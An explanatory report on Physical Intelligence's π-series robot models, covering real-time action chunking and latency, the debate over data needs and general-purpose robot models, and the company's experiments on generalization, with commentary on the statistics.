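Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They ran 480 trials, about 28 hours of robot time, and added a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds in some of them. As the delay grew, throughput with real-time chunking did not fall, while robots that waited for each chunk got steadily slower. When the program averaged overlapping chunks, the added delays made the arms swing so violently that their safety stop was triggered. Without added delay, real-time chunking's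 advantage over waiting was too small to be statistically significant. Each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials, so the results for single tasks are imprecise.

Six months later, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removed the extra calculation by preparing the model during training. The action expert receives the first few commands of a demonstration without noise and is scored only on the rest. The number of noise-free commands varies at random to imitate different delays. The model learns to continue a plan already under way, so the robot needs no corrections later.

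With π0.6 on a remote server, the new version cut the average delay from 135 milliseconds (about seven commands) to 108 (about five). The robots made espresso and folded cardboard boxes about as quickly and reliably as they had with the older version. In simulation, the new version did better once the delay reached two commands, and its lead grew with longer delays. But engineers have to guess the range of delays before training. For π0.7 they chose 0 to 12 commands, or up to 240 milliseconds.

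### Getting a faster reaction

Real-time chunking hides the delay without shortening it. If somebody moves the shirt just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the chunk being calculated won't account for the change, and the robot can't respond until the chunk after that. Lu and colleagues found that if a robot keeps moving while it waits for each chunk, its average reaction time is the calculation time plus half the interval between plans. With a 100-millisecond calculation and a new plan every 25 commands, that comes to 350 milliseconds on average and 600 at worst. A robot that stops to wait would average 400, so moving during the calculation makes it only slightly quicker to react.

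To improve on this, a robot has to replan more often or the model has to calculate faster. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives the calculation time as one run of the backbone plus one run of the action expert per step. On a gaming graphics card, π0 spent 46 milliseconds on the images and the backbone and 27 milliseconds on its ten action steps, for a total of 73. Even with a single action step, it would have needed about 49 milliseconds.

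The action expert takes a larger share of the time on other systems. In *MambaAct* (2026), which proposes a more efficient action expert, the ten steps took 70% of π0.5's total time. *AdaVLA* (2026) reports that they took 558 of 954 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that fits on a robot. Reducing the action expert's work would help much more in those cases.

Lu and colleagues, mostly at the University of Hong Kong, noticed that the first few commands in a chunk are the easiest to predict, because the current scene nearly determines them. Their method, FASTER, finishes the first command after one step instead of ten and sends it to the robot while the model is still refining the others. On an RTX 4090, a fast gaming card, π0.5's first command arrived after 62 milliseconds instead of 80. On the cheaper RTX 4060, it arrived after 239 milliseconds instead of 303. Both delays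 fell by only about a fifth, despite the tenfold cut in steps, because the backbone still has to run first.

They also fine-tuned π0.5 to play table tennis, using about 14 minutes of demonstrations. When the robot stopped to wait for each chunk, it failed to respond to the ball. It did better with the training-based version of real-time chunking, and best with FASTER, which gave it time to turn the racket and gain speed before the ball arrived. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may make the predicted movements slightly less accurate.

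*FlashVLA* (2026) keeps several successive chunks in a queue, each a little noisier than the one before. Each run of the action expert removes some noise from every chunk and finishes the one at the front. After a short warm-up, the robot gets a chunk from every run instead of every tenth. This made producing actions up to 20 times faster, but it requires some further training and doesn't speed up the backbone.

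Physical Intelligence has sped up its own system too. Ai and colleagues report that the simplest version of π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, and that the worst case takes 127 milliseconds, when the model also processes past frames and pictures of the goal. The table converts the delays into the number of commands. Only some of the figures include network time, so small differences mean little.

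| Model and hardware | Action steps | Delay | Commands that pass at 50 a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, RTX 4090 | 10 | 73 ms | 3.7 | Physical Intelligence |
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 10 | 80 ms | 4.0 | Lu and colleagues |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 10 | 303 ms | 15.2 | Lu and colleagues |
| π0.5, Jetson AGX Orin | 10 | 954 ms | 47.7 | *AdaVLA* |
| π0.6, remote H100 | 5 | 108 ms | 5.4 | Black and colleagues |
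| π0.7, H100, simplest version | 5 | 38 ms | 1.9 | Ai and colleagues |
| π0.7, H100, worst case | 5 | 127 ms | 6.4 | Ai and colleagues |

The company plans to sell access to its models over a network, so the total delay will depend on both the hardware and the connection. π0.7 is trained to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Running it on a server with an H100 leaves more than 100 of those milliseconds for the connection, even in the worst case. A customer without a reliable connection would need a computer on the robot. At the speed measured on the Jetson, the robot would use up nearly all of a one-second chunk before the next one was ready.

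## The arguments for and against one model for all robots

Physical Intelligence can control robots with quite different bodies using one network, but that doesn't mean a shared model is better than a separate one for each job. The company bases its case for a shared model on cost, the history of language models and the falling price of robots. Its best-known critics mostly accept that general-purpose robots will come, but they dispute how soon, and whether recordings of camera images and arm movements are the right material to learn from.

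### Spreading the cost of learning

Physical Intelligence argued in the October 2026 post that opened its test service that robotics becomes "insurmountable" if every application has to solve physical intelligence from scratch. The company said in 2025 that 1 to 20 hours of data had been enough to fine-tune π0, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 402*.

How much recording time a general model saves depends on how many jobs share it. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton put the robot data behind π0 at about 10,000 hours, collected in a year. Suppose a new job takes 20 hours of demonstrations with the general model and, at a guess, 500 hours without it. Each job then saves 480 hours, so it would take about 21 jobs to make up for the 10,000 hours. If starting from scratch took only 100 hours, it would take 125 jobs.

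Sharing a model may also shift work from engineering to data collection. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, wrote in Physical Intelligence's February 2026 post that VLAs improve with more data rather than more engineering hours. An engineer's fix for one packing station usually helps only that station, whereas a recording made there could improve the model for everyone who uses it.

### The comparison with language models

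Language models became general when developers trained large networks on huge amounts of varied text. Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine expects the same of robots. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a model with enough varied experience starts to combine skills in new ways. For example, a language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, even though dictionaries use that alphabet only for single words.

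Patel objected that a robot model might never surprise anyone, because people record robot data on purpose, whereas the internet contains countless skills nobody set out to collect. Levine answered with the example of a laundry robot that picked up two T-shirts by accident. It started folding one, found the other in the way, and threw the second shirt back in the bin. Another robot stood a shopping bag upright after it tipped over. He said nobody had been told to record either behaviour, but he suspected that someone had picked up a fallen bag at some point during data collection. The anecdotes therefore don't show whether the robots combined skills in a new way or repeated a combination from their training data. A controlled test would need tasks known to be missing from that data.

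Other laboratories have had similar surprises. In May 2025, six roboticists debated the question at a conference in Atlanta, in an exchange published as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake of MIT described a two-armed robot that cored and sliced apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways engineers used to program by hand.

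Levine doesn't think more of the same data will be enough, though. When Patel asked why the company didn't hire 100 times as many operators at once, Levine said this would teach the robots more tasks, but they also have to become faster, more robust and better at handling unusual cases. The company didn't yet fully know which data would bring those improvements. By this account, Physical Intelligence was still looking for the kind of fairly clear recipe that language-model developers had when they began spending heavily on scale.

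### Good software on cheap arms

Levine told Patel that the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, that the arms he later bought for his Berkeley laboratory cost $30,000 each, and that the company now pays about $3,000 per arm. The 2014 robot was a complete machine with two arms and a wheeled base, so the real drop is smaller than it looks. Levine attributes part of the drop to software. A factory arm that replays stored positions has to return to the same point every time, which takes expensive machinery. A robot that watches its own gripper can correct small errors as it moves, so it can use a less precise arm. Cheaper arms also make it easier to run more robots and so collect more data.

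This works for imprecision but not for breakdowns, since no model can steer an arm with a worn-out motor. Levine says reliability and cost are the hardware problems he thinks about most. Although Physical Intelligence sells no robots, he says it builds a lot of its own equipment and wants a hardware roadmap alongside the one for its models. That is slightly at odds with the idea that other firms can take care of the machines.

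### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, doubts that anyone can collect enough robot data soon. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. His *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view what a large image-and-text model learns from. Goldberg credits Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, with converting the amount of data into years.

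A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Assume 15 trillion tokens of training text, three-quarters of a word per token, and a person who reads 240 words a minute without ever sleeping:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings. At that rate of collection, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to develop a general-purpose robot. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he added that eight hours of teleoperation produce eight hours of data.

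But the rate of data collection can grow. Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would gather about 6,700 robot-years of data in a year and reach 100,000 in 15 years. If the fleet doubled every year, it would reach that total in four years.

| Fleet | Robot-years gathered per year | Time to reach 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambi's machines, average over four years (Goldberg) | 5.5 | About 18,000 years |
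| 1,000 robots, 16 hours a day | 670 | 150 years |
| 10,000 robots, 16 hours a day | 6,700 | 15 years |
| 10,000 robots, doubling every year | 6,700 in the first year | 4 years |

Money is a tighter limit than time. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. Paying teleoperators an assumed $20 an hour for all of it would cost $17.5 billion, roughly eight times what Physical Intelligence has reportedly raised. The company therefore hopes that customers will pay for the robots' time.

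### Whether robots need that much

Goldberg's figure is a reading time, and nobody has shown that an hour of reading teaches a model as much as an hour of folding shirts. Paxton's estimate depends heavily on how many useful tokens each camera frame is worth. He counted each frame as one token because successive frames are nearly identical. At ten frames a second, his target, the equivalent of 2 trillion tokens, would take about 6,300 years of uninterrupted recording, which he raised to 70,000 to allow for idle time and useless data. At 100 tokens a frame, the 6,300 years would fall to 63.

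Levine instead compared the company's data with the datasets that developers use to train models on images and text together. He estimated that those datasets were 10 to 100 times larger, a far smaller gap than Goldberg's. When Patel asked whether robots would need 100 or 1,000 times more data, Levine said that nobody knows, but that it was reasonable to guess they need as much experience as language models do.

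Goldberg thinks they need more. He told Luisa Rodriguez, a host of *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, that there are vastly more possible motions in space than possible sentences. That is true, but language models can learn from a minute fraction of all possible sentences because language is regular. The amount of data robots need therefore depends on how regular physical work is, which the number of possible motions doesn't show. Physical Intelligence's models also start from a backbone already trained on data from the internet, so robot data doesn't have to teach them what a spoon is.

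Video and simulation are cheaper sources of data that might fill some of the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, but exact finger movements are very hard to recover from a flat picture. Robots trained in simulation can walk and do backflips in the real world. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction and tiny deformations, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argued that such substitutes can supplement real robot data but not replace it. One reader called this a tautology. Levine replied that the people who found the essay obvious were split about evenly on whether it was right.

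He compares learning from video to watching a year of sports. Someone who knows beforehand that they will have to play tennis can study the right things, while someone who finds out only afterwards will have wasted much of the year. A model that already controls robots should likewise learn more from video. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of this kind in the company's own models.

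The robotics researcher Eric Jang used to believe that home robots would require millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks that a model can learn most of what it needs from other sources and then needs only a small amount of data from the robot it will control (*Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, 2026). He estimates that a typical 2026 training collection contains millions of hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers, and only tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation.

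If Jang is right, the 100,000-year gap matters much less, but so does any lead Physical Intelligence gains from its own robot recordings. He expects much the same data to benefit every robotics laboratory. He also notes that general models such as GPT-6 Astra have begun to do robot tasks without special training. Physical Intelligence could therefore be right that one model can work for all robots, but another company could supply that model.

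### Whether working robots would supply the data

The 15-year figure counts every robot-hour as useful. Ten thousand robots packing boxes would gather 6,700 years of box-packing data each year, and the later data would teach a model little about making beds. More than four million industrial robots were already in factories in 2023, according to Paxton, but they supply very little useful data because most repeat one task in one place. Goldberg adds that firms also save little of what their robots record.

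A useful fleet has to be spread across many kinds of work, and its owners have to agree to share their recordings. Physical Intelligence, which plans to serve many industries, is better placed to meet the first requirement than a company with one product. Deepak Pathak, who runs the rival startup Skild, told the newsletter Understanding AI that getting such a fleet started is a chicken-and-egg problem, because the robots must be useful before anyone will put them to work.

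Goldberg's solution is to begin with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers split a job into modules, such as locating an object or computing a path for the arm, and can test and repair each one separately. They add learning where it helps, use the machine for a narrow job, and then use the data it collects to move on to a related one. Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages this way and gathered 22 robot-years of data in four years, and the company then moved from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg also cites Waymo's robot taxis. He has a stake in Ambi's success, but the company already has working machines.

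Levine agrees that robots should start working early. He cares most about when they start improving through useful work, and he accepts that they can start sooner on a narrower job. While the robots are still unreliable, he would rely on human help instead of hand-built modules. While developing π0.5, the company found that once the model was good enough, people could improve it by telling the robot what to do next, such as putting the cup in the sink, which takes much less work than teleoperating a demonstration.

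So the two men differ mainly over what should control the first commercial robots. Hand-built modules probably make a sorting machine reliable sooner, but engineers would have to redo much of that work for a laundry robot. A general model takes longer to become reliable at any one job, and is worth the wait only if its skills carry over to other jobs.

### What cameras can't feel

Rodney Brooks, who founded Rethink Robotics, thinks much of the industry is collecting the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that learning succeeded with speech, images and text only after people had spent decades working out how to capture and store them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had established which parts of a sound a listener needs, but nobody has done similar work for touch.

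A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. To show what they contribute, Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops a match, and takes about four times as long.

Brooks aims the essay at Figure and Tesla, which want humanoid robots to learn from videos of people, and he doesn't mention Physical Intelligence. Its robots learn largely from teleoperation, so the recordings contain the arm movements that video lacks. But π0 receives no touch data. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observes that folding towels and T-shirts suits such systems unusually well, because the robot can see its grip and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Laundry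 is also one of Physical Intelligence's favourite demonstrations, and success at it is little evidence that the robots can do work that depends on feel.

The company has a reasonable answer for many jobs. Karol Hausman's point about teleoperated robots cleaning a house also applies to touch, because operators get the work done even though they can barely feel what the gripper is holding. A model with the same camera views could in principle learn to do this too. In the company's tests of real-time chunking, π0.5 struck a match and lit a candle with it. The woman with numb fingers also lit her match, but numbness made her slow, and paying customers care about speed.

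Some jobs can't be done by sight, such as Brooks's example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag and pulling out the right object by feel. Adding touch sensors would help, and Tedrake, who argued for data in the Atlanta debate, thinks robots need them. But the recordings that companies have already made without such sensors contain no touch data, so a good part of the pooled data would be less useful for these jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) takes up Holson's list of challenge tasks, which Brooks also cites. Those tasks test the objection more fairly than additional laundry tasks would.

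### When a mistake stops the line

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user often only has to look again, but a robot that jams a part can stop everything behind it. If a robot handles 200 items an hour, succeeds 99% of the time, and needs two minutes of human help after each failure, it fails twice in an hour of running, which cuts its output by about 6%. If ten such robots work in a row with no storage between them, each failure stops them all. They lose 40 minutes for every hour they run, and output falls by 40%.

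Leslie Kaelbling of MIT raised a related worry in the Atlanta debate, saying that systems built without mathematical models of the world may work "until they suddenly don't". If engineers can't tell in advance where a learned system will fail, a high average success rate gives little assurance of safety in surgery or near heavy machinery.

Levine replies that physical mistakes are often easier to notice and fix. A person may never find out that a chatbot's answer was wrong, but a badly folded shirt is obvious, and the robot can fold it again and learn from the error. For the same reason, he argues that household robots needn't take as long to develop as self-driving cars, which Google began working on in 2009. People let a child wash dishes even though the child may break one, but nobody would let a child learn to drive by making mistakes.

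This answer works well for laundry but poorly for a tightly linked assembly line. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, but customers still buy them because a person can pick it up. Early customers should therefore be those who can put a robot at a separate station with someone on call, and they will care as much about the number of interventions per hour as about the success rate.

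### What each side expects

The forecasts are far enough apart that events should separate them within about ten years.

| Forecaster | Forecast | When it can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, September 2025 | A robot doing work people actually want done, he hopes within one or two years | 2026–2027 |
| Levine, September 2025 | A robot that runs a household on its own, with a median estimate of five years | 2030 |
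| Jang, April 2026 | The first two or three general-purpose home robots go on sale, good enough for a few thousand enthusiasts | October 2027 |
| Goldberg, September 2025 | No humanoid surgeons or butlers within two, five or even ten years | 2035 |
| Brooks, September 2025 | More than ten years until the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity | 2035 |

Levine's first forecast has already come true in a narrow sense, since partner companies were using the models for paid laundry and packing work by February 2026, with people ready to step in. His second forecast contradicts Goldberg's. Physical Intelligence could prosper even if Brooks is right about humanoids. He expects the robots of 2040 to come in many specialised shapes, often with wheels and simple two-fingered grippers, and that market would suit a company selling one model for all of them.

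Experiments can test the disagreement sooner. If the company is right about shared learning, each new model should need fewer demonstrations than the last to learn an unfamiliar job, and data from one kind of robot should improve another. Goldberg's view would gain support if engineered machines ran for hours without help while general models doing the same work still needed people to step in often. Brooks's view would gain support if a robot kept failing at tasks that depend on things its cameras can't see, however many recordings its developers added, but improved once it had a sense of touch.

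## Company experiments on new homes, tasks and robots

To find out how far its models' skills carry over, Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in unfamiliar homes in April 2025. A year later, it tested π0.7 on unfamiliar tasks and on new pairings of task and robot. In between, it tried teaching robots with recordings of people. The company designed and scored all of these experiments itself, and mostly compared the models with its own earlier ones.

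The π0 tests of October 2024 were less ambitious. Physical Intelligence compared π0 with OpenVLA and Octo, another open robot model, on jobs such as folding shirts and clearing tables, and π0 scored far higher. The results also suggested that a general model could beat specialised ones at their own tasks. But π0's test rooms closely resembled those in its training data, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the post introducing its successor. One model could evidently learn many jobs, but the tests did not show whether it could do them in unfamiliar places.

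### Training π0.5 for unfamiliar homes

To tidy a kitchen it has never been in, a robot has to know how to grip a plate and also where plates go. Recording enough homes to cover every case would cost too much, so the company mixed several kinds of data. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, report that 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from something other than mobile robots doing housework. The mixture contained:

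- about 400 hours of two-armed mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes
- recordings from arms fixed to tables or stands in a wider range of homes, since these are much easier to carry around than a mobile robot
- laboratory recordings from many robots, some of them relevant to housework and some not, such as grinding coffee beans
- images from the web with captions, questions or the locations of objects
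- labels that divide long jobs into subtasks, such as "pick up the pillow"
- sessions in which an expert steered a partly trained robot by choosing one subtask after another, used only in the second stage

π0.5 works on two levels. Given camera images o and an instruction ℓ such as "clean the bedroom", it first outputs a subtask s as text, then an action chunk A for that subtask:

p(A, s | o, ℓ) = p(s | o, ℓ) · p(A | o, s)

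The robot's movements depend on the subtask and only indirectly on the original instruction, so different data can teach choosing a subtask and carrying it out. A table-mounted arm that has never cleaned a bedroom can still provide examples of gripping a pillow, while web images and the experts' commands help with choosing what to do next.

The idea came from Hi Robot, a February 2025 system. According to Physical Intelligence's home page, it let robots work through complex tasks step by step and take feedback from people. Hi Robot used one model to choose the steps and another to carry them out, while π0.5 uses the same network for both.

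Black and colleagues compared ways of choosing the subtasks. Results were best when π0.5 chose its own, better than when a human expert chose them, and worst when OpenAI's GPT-4 chose from a list of common subtasks. A version of π0.5 that had trained on subtask labels but skipped the planning step came second, so much of the benefit comes from having the labels in training.

### Cleaning homes the robot had never entered

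The company tested its robots in three real homes, where they had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The training data included these tasks but not the homes or the objects in them. The company ran ten trials per task, most of them two to five minutes long. Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home. Scores in the company's mock kitchens and bedrooms were similar to those in the real ones, so they ran the more detailed comparisons in the mock rooms.

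These scores are percentages of points, which can be much higher than the share of jobs finished. In the drawer task, a robot gets one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. If it picks up the item and opens the drawer but never puts the item in, it scores 50%. The company also left out cancelled trials, including those in which a robot broke down, so the averages don't account for breakdowns that a household would experience.

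The robot had some recurring problems. It failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its own arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

The most useful experiment for the business trained models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 homes. Each model trained on the same number of distinct examples, so adding homes increased the variety of the data but not the amount. Scores generally rose with the number of homes. The 104-home model did about as well as a comparison model whose training data included the test homes.

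Both models also learned from data from the other robots and the web. Without that data, the model did significantly worse, even when it had recordings from the test homes, so broad experience helped more than practice in the same kitchen. One company can record a hundred homes, though homes in another country might differ more from the training set than the test homes did.

To find out which sources mattered, the researchers retrained the model with one source missing at a time. In one test the robot faced five objects and had to move the one named in the instruction, which the testers had placed farther away than the others. A robot that ignored the words would choose correctly about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence published these results:

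| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: chose correctly | Familiar kinds: put away | New kinds of object: chose correctly | New kinds: put away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The web data helped only with new kinds of object, such as a funnel or safety goggles, while recordings from other robots helped in every test. Removing the recordings from fixed arms lowered performance the most, but these came from many extra homes as well as from other robots, so the drop reflects the loss of both. The laboratory recordings are a cleaner test because none came from homes. Without them, success with new objects fell from 94% to 49%, which is good evidence that data from one kind of robot can help another.

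The full model did better with new kinds of object than with familiar ones, but the two tests were probably not equally hard. The new-object test used only a drawer and five items, while the other also included a sink. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons between columns.

### What ten trials can show

A robot that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials may not succeed 80% of the time over thousands of trials in the same conditions. A robot with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at least 8 times in about one of every 18 ten-trial tests.

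The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It includes every true rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate r, given n trials:

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With r = 0.8 and n = 10, the condition holds for every p from about 0.49 to 0.94. About 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate.

| Result | Observed rate | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
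| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Comparisons between two models are even less reliable. If one model succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and the other in 5 of 10, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

The π0.5 comparisons were more reliable than this. Each model had 40 trials, ten on each of four tasks, and was scored with partial credit, which gives more information than pass or fail. The testers also alternated between models so that a change in the room would affect them all. But three real homes are a small sample, and more trials in the same three wouldn't make it larger.

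### Teaching robots with recordings of people

Collecting even 400 hours of mobile-robot recordings takes a lot of work, and a person with a camera is much cheaper than a robot with an operator. In December 2025, Kareer and colleagues tested whether π0.5 could learn directly from people. Data collectors wore cameras on their heads and both wrists while doing household jobs by hand. Software tracked 17 points on each hand in three dimensions and converted the palm's position into an equivalent gripper position. The model learned when to close its gripper from robot data alone, because it is hard to measure from video how far a hand is open.

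The researchers treated the human body as one more embodiment. They fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task, with no special method for matching the two. Each test included something covered only in the human recordings. For example, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, but only the human data covered sorting them by colour.

| Test | What only the human data covered | Human data | Robot data only | With human data |
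|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

The researchers say the method can nearly double performance. Scores did nearly double on the two tidying tasks, but the average of all four scores rose by a little over half, from about 42% to 66%. Sorting eggs at random into two cartons would get about half of them right, so the original egg score of 57% showed almost no ability to sort.

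The main finding was that adding the human recordings helped only if π0.5 had already trained on a sufficient variety of scenes, tasks and robots. Beyond that point, the benefit grew with variety. Kareer and colleagues also plotted the backbone's internal representations of the human and robot recordings. These fell into separate groups without earlier robot training, but overlapped with more varied training. They suggest that the overlap explains why the human recordings help, which is plausible, but so far they have shown only that the overlap and the benefit increase together. The more varied training sets were also larger, so quantity may account for part of the effect.

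If this result holds up, the company's existing robot data becomes more valuable as it collects cheaper human data. But the result doesn't show that robots can learn from YouTube videos, because the 14 hours of recordings came from people who wore special equipment, kept their hands in view and repeated the same tasks used in the tests. For the tidying tasks, they recorded in the home where the robot would later work. The method is a cheap way to prepare a robot for a particular place, but someone has to make recordings there first.

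### What goes into a π0.7 prompt

π0 and π0.5 received little more than a short description of the task. π0.7, from April 2026, also accepts information about how to do it. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits this way of training, more than the model's architecture, for the improvement. Besides the task, a prompt can contain:

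- **Subtask:** the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door".
- **Subgoal images:** pictures of what the robot's cameras should see once the step is done.
- **Speed:** the length of the whole attempt, in bins of 500 time steps, or ten seconds on most of the company's robots.
- **Quality:** a score from 1 to 5.
- **Mistake:** whether the robot gets something wrong in this part of the recording, such as missing a grasp.

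A separate model produces the subgoal images. It has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7, and the company built it from BAGEL, an open model that generates and edits images. An image can show details that words leave out, such as where the gripper should hold the fridge handle. The image model also learned from web images and videos of people, which gives it knowledge that the robot data lacks. It generates new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. According to Ai and colleagues, this takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips, and π0.7 needs a fifth. That is a lot of hardware for one robot, so customers would have to find the images worth the cost.

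Only a quarter of the training examples included subgoal images, which show the near future. These images make it much easier to work out the movement, so a model that always had them might not learn enough to do it without them. The training program also left out other parts of the prompt at random so that the model can work with whichever parts it receives.

### Learning from bad attempts

The quality, speed and mistake labels let the company train on recordings it would otherwise have to throw away. Suppose that 40% of the recordings of some moment in a task show a good movement and 60% a poor one. A model trained on all of them without labels learns the mixture:

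p(A | o) = 0.4 · p(A | o, good) + 0.6 · p(A | o, poor)

If 60% of the recordings show a poor movement, a model that learns them perfectly will make that movement 60% of the time. With labels in the prompt, the model learns the good and poor movements separately, and the working robot is prompted only for the good one. The company always requests a quality of 5 and no mistakes, and it sets the speed so that only 15% of the recordings of that task were faster.

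The poor recordings are still useful because clumsy attempts leave objects in odd positions that never occur in careful demonstrations. A robot trained on these situations is more likely to recover from them.

For the harder tasks, the company also exaggerates the effect of the labels. At each flow-matching step the model predicts the movement once with the labels and once without, and the program pushes the result further in the direction of the difference:

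v = v(with labels) + β · [v(with labels) − v(without labels)]

If the two predictions for a joint are 1.0 and 0.9 and β is 1.7, the result is 1.17.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models from scratch to fold T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed and used the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, each time with and without labels. Adding poorer demonstrations could make the model worse without labels, but models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average demonstration got worse. This matters for the plan to learn from robots working for customers, because they will produce many mediocre attempts.

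### Matching the specialists

The company then tested whether π0.7 could match models specialised for one job, as it had suggested in 2024. It compared π0.7 with the π\*0.6 models, each trained with reinforcement learning on a single task, at espresso making, box building and laundry. π0.7 had similar success rates without any extra training for the task, and higher throughput on boxes and on the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt. On six further jobs, including peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, it came close to versions of π0.6 fine-tuned for each one.

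One model can therefore hold many specialist skills, which would make the company's service much simpler to run. But π0.7's training data included recordings of the π\*0.6 specialists from their training, so part of its skill is copied from models the company had to train first. When the researchers removed all recordings of earlier models' test runs from the training data, π0.7 did significantly worse on all of these tasks, especially in throughput. It also did worse when they kept the recordings but removed the labels. A customer with a new and demanding job may still need to train a specialist before a general model can learn it.

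### Following instructions that go against habit

A robot that has always put dishes in one bin and rubbish in another may keep doing so even when told otherwise. To test for this, Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the reverse, putting seven dishes and utensils in the rubbish bin and five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the recordings made for this task only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. The earlier models struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did significantly better. The generated images were critical to its success on the microwave task.

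The company also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Across 14 scenarios of three to six consecutive instructions each, π0.7 followed clearly more instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. On an office desk, all the models could follow plain requests such as picking up a spoon, but π0.7 did much better when asked to pick up the object one would use to eat soup.

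### Folding a shirt on the wrong robot

The test most relevant to the company's central claim was folding laundry with a pair of heavy industrial UR5e arms. The test was zero-shot, meaning the model had no examples of that task on that robot. The company had recorded laundry folding mainly on a pair of small, light arms. The model had controlled the UR5e pair in other tasks, though, so the experiment didn't test the model on an entirely new robot.

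π0.7 didn't simply replay the movements of the small robot. People steering the small arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation. They knew how to fold shirts with the small arms but had never tried it with the UR5e pair. Each had three attempts and no practice. The shirt started flat on the table instead of in a pile for both the operators and the model.

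| | Average share of points | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

Ai and colleagues call the two comparable, which is fair but imprecise. They don't give the number of robot trials. If it was ten, the robot's true success rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Even with 30 trials on each side, the robot could really be about 20 percentage points better or worse than the operators. (The human figure has a small flaw too. No whole number of successes in 30 trials gives 80.6%, though 25 out of 31 would.)

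In the test, the model handled a change of robot about as well as skilled operators did on their first few tries. Those tries are a poor measure of how well people fold shirts, because the UR5e is hard to steer precisely and the operators were controlling it in an unfamiliar way. The model's ability to switch robots could save a lot of money, because a company could record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and then use the skill on industrial arms, where recording is slow and expensive.

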